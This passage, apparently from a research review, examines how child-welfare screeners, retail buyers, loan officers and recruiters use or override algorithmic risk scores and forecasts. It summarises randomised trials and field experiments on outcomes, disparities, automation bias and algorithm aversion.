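The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams could see the risk scores for a random half of the households and saw no score for the rest. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group.

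### Fewer injuries, but no more investigations

Much abuse never comes to light, so Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit linked to maltreatment, including injuries, emergencies and exposure to drugs, into a single index of harm.

The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see. For comparison, it was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who went into foster care during the trial than for the others. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, to roughly 13 per 100 children instead of 16. The number of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by about 60%, or around 20 children.

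The fall in injuries narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068), and the fall in the index narrowly meets it (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills preregistered the kinds of visit, but not the method of combining them or the analysis of the worst 1%. The January 2025 version of the paper reported a 29% fall in injuries among the 3,431 children with a longer follow-up. The revision uses all 4,681 children because Grimon and Mills had not preregistered that restriction.

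Two checks make chance a less likely explanation. The score made no difference to low-priority hospital visits, which have less to do with maltreatment. It also made no difference for children whose scores the team tried to look up but could not see because of a fault. The tool's developers supported the evaluation, though neither researcher works for them.

Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they could see the score. When they could see it, they did not investigate high-scoring children more often or offer families more of any other service the researchers could measure.

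### Better choices among families with similar scores

In an invented example, two families both score 17 because of investigations several years ago. A teacher has reported that a child in the first family comes to school in dirty clothes. A neighbour has reported that a violent former partner has moved back in with the second. The team might otherwise spend most of its time piecing together two long histories, but the scores show at once that both are serious, so it can concentrate on what has changed. If it then investigates the second family instead of the first, it has chosen better, but the average score of the families it investigates is the same.

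Random allocation meant that the children in the two halves of the trial had the same average risk before any decision, so Grimon and Mills could test whether the teams' choices had improved. If the children the teams left alone later came to less harm in one half, the teams there must have been better at recognising who was safe. With the score available, those children were 0.06 standard deviations lower on the harm index, though this difference also falls just short of significance.

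The investigators' findings are consistent with this. When the team had seen the score, investigators recorded an injury in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when the team had not seen it. Investigators did not normally see the score, so it probably did not affect how hard they looked for injuries.

Teams can have sensible reasons not to investigate a child with a high score. Nearly a third of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year, and another investigation might have added little. But when teams could not see the score, they missed some children in serious danger. Among children who scored 20 and were not investigated, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when teams could not see the score, and 0.1 above it when they could.

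### Evidence from the teams' notes

Grimon and Mills think that the score freed workers to attend to facts it did not contain, and looked for signs of this in the meeting notes. When the score was available, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points, from 59%. The share with words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", rose by 4.3 points, from 65%.

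These changes are small, and they only partly support the explanation. The words about time include "history" and "previous", which refer to the past, which the score summarises. The screen also listed a score for each child in the household, which may be why teams mentioned siblings more often. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that any number on the screen might have reminded workers to think about the family's history.

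Stronger support comes from the kinds of case in which children benefited. The researchers used three separate signs that a case was complicated.

| Sign of a complicated case | Share of children | Change in harm index, complicated cases | Change in harm index, other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes expressed uncertainty | 52% | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Discussion lasted at least 15 minutes | 27% | −0.11 | −0.01 |
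| Child had a recent hospital visit of a worrying kind | 16% | −0.32 | 0.00 |

Almost all the benefit was in the complicated cases, as would be expected if the score saved workers effort that they then put to better use. But the pattern doesn't rule out other explanations. Without the score, children in complicated cases came to more harm than children in other cases, so any improvement in decisions had more room to show up there.

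### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided, because the law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened in such a group, using the children whose teams had no score. They assumed that the algorithm would select the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation.

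Nobody knows what would have happened to the children on whom the team and the algorithm would have disagreed. The table gives rough numbers for 100 children, on the assumption that the two would agree only as often as expected by chance. This is a fair approximation because the teams' choices had so little to do with the scores.

| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
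|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | 9 children: outcome known | 21 children: assumed to do no worse without an investigation |
| Team did not investigate | 21 children: outcome depends on how much an investigation would help | 49 children: outcome known |

So the estimate depends on assumptions for about 42 children in every 100. The assumption for the top right favours the algorithm, because some of those children presumably needed the visit. For the bottom left, the researchers tried a range of values for the benefit of an investigation, each time using the same value for every child.

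Teams with the score did slightly better than this generous version of the algorithm unless an investigation reduced harm by more than one standard deviation, about twice the gap between children in foster care and other children. But the difference was well within the margin of error. The trial is therefore good evidence that workers do better with the score than without it, but much weaker evidence that they do better than the algorithm would alone.

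Workers might also find a different algorithm harder to outperform. This one did not use the new report, but the think tank FREOPP says many predictive tools do use details from the person who made the report. Grimon and Mills argue that leaving the report out may have helped, because workers knew exactly what they had to add. That is plausible, but testing it would require a second group of teams with a score that also used the report.

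### Results by race and income

Among children whose scores the teams could not see, harm was higher for Black, Hispanic and poorer children, and for girls. The estimates suggest that showing teams the score narrowed these gaps by 55% to 82%, but none of the four reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four together, which the researchers later traced to an error in how they used their statistical software.

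The clearest equity result was that showing teams the score almost eliminated a gap of about 43 percentage points between how likely they were to investigate Black children with below-average scores and other children with below-average scores. The change was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not in the preregistered version or when the researchers added hospital records of race. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in the comparison had as few as 23.

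Following the algorithm alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did. This may be because the algorithm relies on past contact with the agency, which poorer families tend to have more of.

### Supervisors who did follow the score

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied supervisors in Northampton County who decided which child referrals needed closer scrutiny. Over 14 months, the supervisors saw a risk score along with the usual records for a random part of 4,752 referrals. When supervisors saw the score, the children at highest predicted risk received more services and went into foster care more often, while little changed for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

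In Colorado, the law and the details of the new report often determined whether to investigate, so the score had less influence. Northampton's supervisors were deciding where to direct attention, and a summary of risk may be more relevant to that decision. The two trials also measured success differently. A fall in later reports is encouraging, but foster care could contribute to it, because children in care spend less time with the parents someone might otherwise have reported. In Colorado, hospital visits for injuries fell, but the number of later reports did not change significantly.

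If an agency had judged its workers by how often they agreed with the score, it would have counted Northampton as a success and Colorado as a failure.

A third study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), found smaller effects. It covered a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical constraint, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk families and put more of them on a gentler track, called an assessment. They treated higher-risk families no differently, and the effects faded over time. Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool, so she had no obvious reason to play down the benefits of such scores.

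The fading matters because the Colorado trial lasted only 17 months, and its researchers call for longer studies. Workers may come to treat the score as routine, as doctors do with drug alerts.

### When the software displayed the wrong score

The best-known tool of this kind is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. Its first version used two models, one to predict whether a child would go into care and the other to predict whether someone would report the child again. The worker taking the call saw a single number, the highest score from either model for any child in the report. If the score for going into care was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

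The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, for instance for counts of past events, so the software had shown the wrong score for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used this fault to study whether workers had followed the wrong scores as readily as the right ones.

After the county introduced the tool, workers' decisions moved closer to the scores, but workers were less likely to follow a score that was wrong. They did especially well when the score was too low, and did not overlook families merely because a low score made them seem safe. This is the opposite of the omission errors that Skitka's students made.

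Workers could behave this way without noticing the fault. They had heard the call and could see the county's records, so their own view of the family would tend to agree with the score the software should have displayed. A worker who kept thinking for herself would therefore disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones. This is a modest form of appropriate reliance, and it depended on her having information that the fault had not affected.

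Fogliato and colleagues found a slight automation bias in cases where workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave a family alone, though even then most workers overrode the wrong scores. There is little other direct evidence on whether making disagreement harder leads officials to accept wrong advice, as critics of the Home Office's rule fear.

The study is limited because many of the errors were mild and the fault did not affect families at random. A score also counted as wrong if it differed from the one the tool should have produced, so the study could not show whether each override was best for the child.

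They also found that the workers' decisions produced much smaller racial and economic disparities than the algorithm would have on its own, but about the same disparities as before the county had the tool. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines the same question. Haim and Vaithianathan summarise a 2023 version of that work as finding that the tool narrowed the gap between Black and white children in investigations and removals from home. The two teams disagree about whether the tool reduced disparities, but neither found that it made them worse.

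### Why workers discount the score

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of discussions between caseworkers. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said this was because the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and to particular risk factors, and lacked context. They seldom changed their decisions to match the score, but they did not object on principle to the use of algorithms.

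The workers' criticism that the score "only knows the history" is accurate. In Colorado, for example, the score depended mainly on the past and took no account of the new report. But the criticism applies to every family's score, so it doesn't help a worker decide which scores to discount. If she gives this reason whenever a score surprises her, she is using it much as the bail judges used "flight risk". It becomes a good reason when she can add what has changed, for example that the father who caused the earlier reports has left the home.

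*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of a child abuse hotline, found that newer workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than did those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. Senior workers were also far more likely to order an investigation, even when the score and other features of the case were the same. This difference alone doesn't show whether they had learned to recognise dangers that the algorithm misses or had kept a cautious habit.

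A more fundamental objection is that these tools predict whether the agency will take a child into care, not whether someone will harm the child. Placement depends partly on the agency's own decisions. If workers used to remove children from some kinds of family too readily, an algorithm trained on those decisions will rate similar families as dangerous.

Allegheny County has accepted a related criticism. Its Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that later versions of the tool still predict placement but no longer predict further reports, because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

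Defenders reply that the score also predicts harm, though nobody designed it to. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), a commentary, cites research that compared the Allegheny scores with medical records. The 5% of children with the highest scores had almost three times the injury rate of the lower-scoring half, and about ten times the rate of injuries from abuse. In Colorado, children with higher scores also went on to have more hospital visits of the kinds linked to maltreatment.

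This is good evidence against the claim that the score has nothing to do with harm. It is less useful for judging a single family, because the worst outcomes are rare even among children with high scores. In the Allegheny research, the suicide rate was 1.0 per thousand in the high-scoring group and 0.1 per thousand in the other. The worry about past decisions also remains, since a score can be related to injuries and still overrate the danger in families the agency has watched most closely. A worker can allow for both problems by treating a high score as a reason to look more closely, not as a finding about the parents.

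### Whether it helps to discuss the score in a group

The Colorado workers had to reach agreement as a team, whereas in most of the other cases one person received the advice and decided alone. Grimon and Mills think the need to agree may have contributed to the tool's success. A worker who wanted to dismiss a score had to do so in front of colleagues, who might know something about the family or ask why. One person could search the records while another took notes, so nobody had to do everything in a few minutes. The team also heard the report before the score, so members could form their own views first without committing to them in writing.

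The direct evidence for this is limited. Team size varied from day to day, and the benefits seemed larger in bigger teams, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Bigger teams did achieve more equal results on some measures, but the agency had not assigned workers to teams at random, and no one in the trial decided alone.

Other studies give reasons for doubt. Skitka's students made as many errors in pairs as alone. The teams Haim and Vaithianathan studied also discussed cases, but the score's influence on them still faded. In Wildeman's transcripts, caseworkers used discussion to explain why the algorithm was wrong, and colleagues who share an intuition can easily reassure one another.

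The way a team runs its discussion may therefore matter more than the team's size. A supervisor who reads out a surprising score could ask what in the new report would explain it, and then what would count against the team's first view. These questions are similar to the ones reflection machines show a single expert, and asking them would add only a minute or two to a meeting the team already holds.

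## Loan officers, recruiters and retail buyers

A company can test its employees' overrides by carrying out some of them, ignoring others at random, and comparing the profits, which a court or a child-protection agency cannot do. One retailer ran this test. Studies of lenders and recruiters add evidence on when resisting advice helps and why experienced staff resist it.

### Buyers who kept the parts the software wanted to remove

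In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a US retailer of replacement car parts whose buyers choose which parts the stores carry. A car model has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model. The retailer turns over its stock only about once a year, so an unwanted part fills shelf space for a long time. A store that lacks a part loses the sale, because a driver whose car has broken down will not wait for a back order.

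The retailer gave the buyers software that forecast demand for each part at each store, using local car registrations, the weather and past sales. The software recommended removing weak sellers. According to George Mason University, where Kushwaha teaches, the buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations, and the retailer wanted to know whether they did so out of pride or knowledge.

In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, some stores followed the buyers' overrides, while a random selection of others followed the software instead. The stores that followed the overrides made 5.77% less profit.

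The overrides raised profit by more than 23% on parts that were new to the market, but they lost money on mature and declining products, which made up most of the range.

New parts have no sales history for the software to learn from, but the buyers could get information about them from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from manufacturers such as Bosch. The manufacturers therefore learn early which parts fail often. In interviews, the researchers found that buyers and suppliers exchanged this kind of news all the time. A supplier's tip about a new part is close to a broken leg in Meehl's sense, because it is solid evidence about demand that the software lacks. For a part that has been on sale for years, the sales record probably already reflects most of what a supplier could add.

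This suggests a simple rule of accepting overrides on new parts and refusing them on old ones. The retailer would not have to decide which buyers to trust. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, supports a similar rule. Managers there improved the forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but made them worse when under pressure from stakeholders.

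Buyers can also contribute what they know without making the final decision. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan and other colleagues, 2025) reports a second experiment at a car-parts chain. Merchants could change the sales forecast fed into an inventory algorithm, which then calculated how much to stock. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than with full automation. The adjustments helped most for products with high margins, short histories or large suppliers.

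The two experiments concerned different decisions, so they do not prove that changing a forecast is better than overriding a recommendation. But letting buyers change the forecast is attractive because a buyer who has heard that a part is failing early knows something about demand, without having any special knowledge of how many to put in each store.

The second experiment also showed that a more accurate forecast does not always bring more profit. Running out of a high-margin part, for instance, may cost more than holding one too many. A company that judged its buyers' adjustments only by forecast accuracy could therefore stop adjustments that were making money.

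### Loan officers who could see the algorithm's reasons

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, had people evaluate loan applications with an algorithm's help. The evaluators received either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or did not. In all four conditions, the evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. Such an improvement was rare in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

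The algorithm was already highly accurate. Tian Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons hardly made them disagree with it more often, but it made their disagreements more accurate, because they could notice when the reasons contradicted each other.

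The loan evaluators benefited more from the reasons than people in the meal experiment did, because they could use them to test a particular recommendation. Suppose the software recommends refusing a loan and lists a steady income and a clean repayment record among its main reasons. Those facts should count in the applicant's favour, so the officer has grounds to look again. She would have no such grounds if the software listed three missed payments.

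A different way of deciding was much less useful. Evaluators who had one disagreed with the algorithm more, but their decisions were no better. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. For example, if an algorithm is right in 90 of 100 cases, an officer who overrides eight recommendations and is right about six of them raises the number of correct decisions to 94. One who overrides 30 gets at most 80 right, even if she catches all ten of the algorithm's mistakes, because the other 20 overrides are wrong.

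Because of the overrides, evaluators who worked with the algorithm also rejected fewer good borrowers, without approving significantly more borrowers who later defaulted.

Explaining a recommendation may not always help. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) reports a field experiment in which explanations sharpened the conflict between how an algorithm appeared to represent the world and what the user believed, and affected the quality of decisions. A loan officer who believes that low income leads to default may reject a sound recommendation after learning that it rests mainly on how long the applicant has held a job, because a conflict with her own theory feels much like a contradiction in the algorithm.

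A machine's explanations probably also help a loan officer more when she has information to check them against. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company and found that evaluators' decisions improved significantly when they had both plentiful information and the machine's explanations. The combination led them to rethink cases and reduced gender bias.

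### What an officer can learn from a borrower

The loan evaluators improved on the algorithm by catching its mistakes. An officer who talks to the borrower can also learn things that no database contains. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company that had let software make all its small-business lending decisions from 2021 to mid-2023 and then brought loan officers back. One reason was that regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer cover high risks by charging more.

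The software uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who interviews the borrower online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons.

The researchers examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The average profit was 13,153 yuan, against an estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the software. But on about 43% of the loans, the officer's changes reduced the profit.

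Even the average gain is less impressive than it looks. The officers approved credit lines about 27% larger than the software recommended and earned about 9% more, so much of their advantage came from lending more. To estimate the gain, the researchers also assumed that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the software's terms. The software had recommended refusing about 61% of these loans, so the researchers had to assume what the company would have earned by lending that money to someone else.

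Comparing kinds of loan is more informative. The table shows how much more or less the officer added, in yuan per 100 yuan lent, when each circumstance applied.

| Circumstance | Difference in what the officer added |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that relatives would support the borrower | +0.5 |
| Officer noted an explanation for a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.4 |
| Officer wrote unusually long comments | +0.4 |
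| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.0 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in the number of approvals | −0.7 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.5 |
| Officer asked for information the software had already processed | −0.5 |
| Officer approved the loan close to a public holiday | −0.4 |
| Officer approved the loan in the busiest hours of the day | −0.2 |

One officer recorded that work on the family home had raised a borrower's debts and was now complete. The software had data on the debts but not on the completion of the work. Sharing a home town with a borrower might also give an officer private information, but the harm outweighed any such benefit, probably because officers were more lenient with people from their home town.

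Chen and colleagues interpret two rows of the table, on loans from other lenders and on repeated requests for information, as signs of algorithm aversion. Both are indirect evidence, because a borrower with several lenders is a complicated case and an officer may have a good reason to look at a document herself. But one officer at the company expressed the attitude directly, telling the researchers that, with over ten years' experience, "we have better judgement than the model."

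In July 2024 the company began giving defaults as much weight as the number of loans approved when it evaluated officers. Afterwards, information about family support and business prospects added more to profit, and home-town ties no longer did significant harm. But the signs of aversion and fatigue became more costly. With more at stake, officers may have trusted their own judgement more or worn themselves out. The company also reorganised its departments at about that time, so the new policy may not explain all of the change.

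Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in trade credit, where suppliers let customers pay later. All the lenders saw a machine's recommendations, and half had extra freedom to depart from them. Credit risk fell more when lenders had this freedom, especially for private clients without social media accounts, on whom the machine presumably had less data. The new car parts showed the same pattern.

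### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people contribute most when they stay alert, better advice could make them less useful. Dell'Acqua makes this argument with a simple model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A recruiter can accept the AI's advice or do her own check, which takes effort but always reveals the right answer.

Suppose checking takes enough effort that a recruiter does it only when she thinks the AI's advice has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the advice leaves her 80% sure about a candidate, she checks and makes the right decision. If a better AI leaves her 95% sure, she accepts its advice without checking and is wrong 5% of the time. Her accuracy has fallen from 100% to 95% because the AI improved. Not checking lowers her accuracy unless the AI is perfect.

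To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to read 44 job applications each and decide whether each candidate's mathematical ability was good enough for an interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had one that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and the figure was in their instructions. The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback on each, and only the last 32 counted.

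| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Decision was right | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate spent much longer on each application than those whose AI was 85% accurate. Recruiters with the more accurate AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the clearest effect is that less accurate advice made recruiters work harder.

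The evidence that the extra work improved decisions is weak. The one-point difference in right decisions could easily be due to chance. The recruiters with the weaker AI did better only on the score that accounted for confidence, and that difference is borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, points out that the better AI would have scored 85% alone, while the recruiters using it scored about 74%. The averages imply that they overrode it in about 26 of every 100 applications, correcting a mistake in roughly eight and introducing one in roughly 18. By that measure, they relied on the AI too little. Collins also notes that the instructions praised the better AI more warmly, which may have affected how recruiters behaved. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences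 in time and effort.

The model's main assumption also failed in this task. Recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time, so checking did not reliably reveal the answer. An employer who deliberately supplied worse AI to keep such recruiters alert would pay for a lot of extra work and gain almost nothing. The idea has more promise in jobs where a careful check nearly always finds the right answer.

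Most of the benefit from the weaker AI went to experienced recruiters, whose share of right decisions rose by about three percentage points, compared with less than half a point for the others. The near-perfect AI raised experienced recruiters' share by only 11 points, compared with 17 for the others. Dell'Acqua thinks this is because experienced recruiters rely more on their own judgement, which helps when the advice is poor and hurts when it is excellent. These comparisons are within a small sample, so they are suggestive at best.

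### Whether experience helps

In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury offer a general account of this pattern, which they tested on corporate IT support workers. Experience makes people better at spotting wrong advice, but also more averse to accurate advice. People improve quickly at spotting errors at first and then more slowly, since they learn less in their tenth year on a job than in their first. Aversion is more common among experts. Allen and Choudhury therefore argue that people with moderate experience do best with an algorithm.

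In a set of experiments reported in *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people generally gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when the alternative to the algorithm's advice was their own estimate. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

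A habit of discounting all advice would explain both this result and the seemingly conflicting one from the experiments on radiologists, where experience gave some protection against wrong advice. To show that experience makes people better at choosing which advice to follow, a study has to include both good and bad advice and find that experts discount mainly the bad advice.

Experience can also mislead because it feels like information the software lacks. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarises 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, describes a study of ridesharing drivers. The drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation about where to go if it contradicted their own experience of that place and time, or if other drivers were doing something else. A driver's memory of a few dozen evenings is real evidence, but the platform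 may have data on thousands of drivers, so its recommendation probably already reflects evidence of the same kind.

Experts' indifference to a score can also be useful. Two equally good models may give the same person different scores for reasons unrelated to that person. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) found in a randomised field experiment in college admissions that such arbitrary differences had little effect on experts' decisions. This protects applicants from the luck of which model the college chose. However, the result would be the same if the experts ignored the scores entirely.

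### Finding out why people override

A buyer who keeps a part in stock against the software's advice may have information from a supplier, overrate her own judgement, dislike following software, or want to look indispensable. A company can start to distinguish these reasons by changing one condition at a time and checking whether the overrides change. Several experiments have used this method.

Staff with real knowledge need help using it only where it improves the decision. In the special issue, Balakrishnan and colleagues studied people who forecast demand with an algorithm's help. They tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time. Suppose a buyer expects to sell 200 units, the software predicts 100, and she always settles on the midpoint, 150. She has moved too far towards the software if her figure comes from a supplier's news of a large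 order, and not far enough if it comes from a hunch. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem, because they could see whether their own information was already in the forecast.

That remedy costs almost nothing and would suit the bail judges who gave "flight risk" as a reason. An organisation could instead ask staff for the missing fact or a revised forecast and leave the rest to the software, as the car-parts chain did.

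In a study of hotels, also in the special issue, managers had valuable information that the pricing algorithm lacked, but they didn't change prices often enough because leaving them alone was easier. The researchers estimated that the hotels would do substantially better if they let the algorithm set prices on its own.

Overconfident people need evidence about their own performance. In an online experiment, Dargnies and colleagues asked 754 managers whether to leave hiring decisions to an algorithm. Giving managers feedback on how well they had hired raised the share who delegated from 34% to 50%, while explaining how the algorithm worked made little difference. An employer could go further and show each person how her overrides had turned out for each kind of case. A buyer at the car-parts retailer might then learn that she judged new parts well and old ones poorly, which is more useful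 to her than a general warning about overconfidence.

### Letting people adjust the answer

Some people resist advice because they want a say in the result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who had named algorithm aversion in 2015, found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

A company could let a buyer move each forecast up or down by at most 10%. This would satisfy her wish for some control and limit the damage from a bad adjustment. But it would also block large adjustments justified by information the software lacks, such as when she knows that a new part will sell three times as well as predicted. The company would need a separate process for large changes, in which buyers explain what fact each change is based on.

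Letting people adjust the algorithm's forecasts makes those forecasts slightly worse on average if the people have nothing to add. The company accepts this loss of accuracy to get people to use the algorithm at all. That is worthwhile if they would otherwise ignore it, but not if they would have accepted its forecasts anyway.

### How an override looks to the boss

People also think about what their choices reveal to others. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a workplace where highly skilled workers have better information than the algorithm and should sometimes override it, while low-skilled workers have worse information and should always follow it. If only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, every override would be a sign of skill, so in the model low-skilled workers also override it to appear skilled. They do this even though they know the algorithm is more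 accurate, so training them to trust it would not help.

Weitzner's argument is theoretical, but David Almog found similar behaviour in a 2025 field experiment. Workers followed AI recommendations less often when their evaluator could see them doing so, and they performed worse.

Workers may also follow advice they believe is wrong because they fear punishment for overriding it. In an experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, workers received AI recommendations and managers then set the workers' bonuses. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers Are Punished For Overriding AI Decisions* reports that managers reduced the bonuses of workers who had overridden the AI, even when those workers had made better decisions. A worker who expects this has a reason to withhold her private information. Bail judges may feel the same pressure, since a recommendation can shield them from blame.

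Which of the two pressures is stronger probably depends on how managers interpret an override. If they see it as a mark of expertise, staff will override the advice for show, and if they see it as disobedience, the result will be automation bias. Both pressures would weaken if the evaluator could not see whether each decision followed the advice, because she could then judge only the results. The company could still record the overrides and analyse them separately, for instance by kind of product, to learn where its staff outperform the software.

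Employers need a long enough record to judge staff fairly by results. One bad loan is weak evidence about the officer who approved it, and a worker whose pay depends on a handful of outcomes will still want the software's recommendation as an excuse. The Chinese lender's new policy was based on defaults over the previous 12 months, which is more sensible. But it did not make officers use the software's advice better, so an employer that pays for good results may still have to show its staff which of their overrides produce them.
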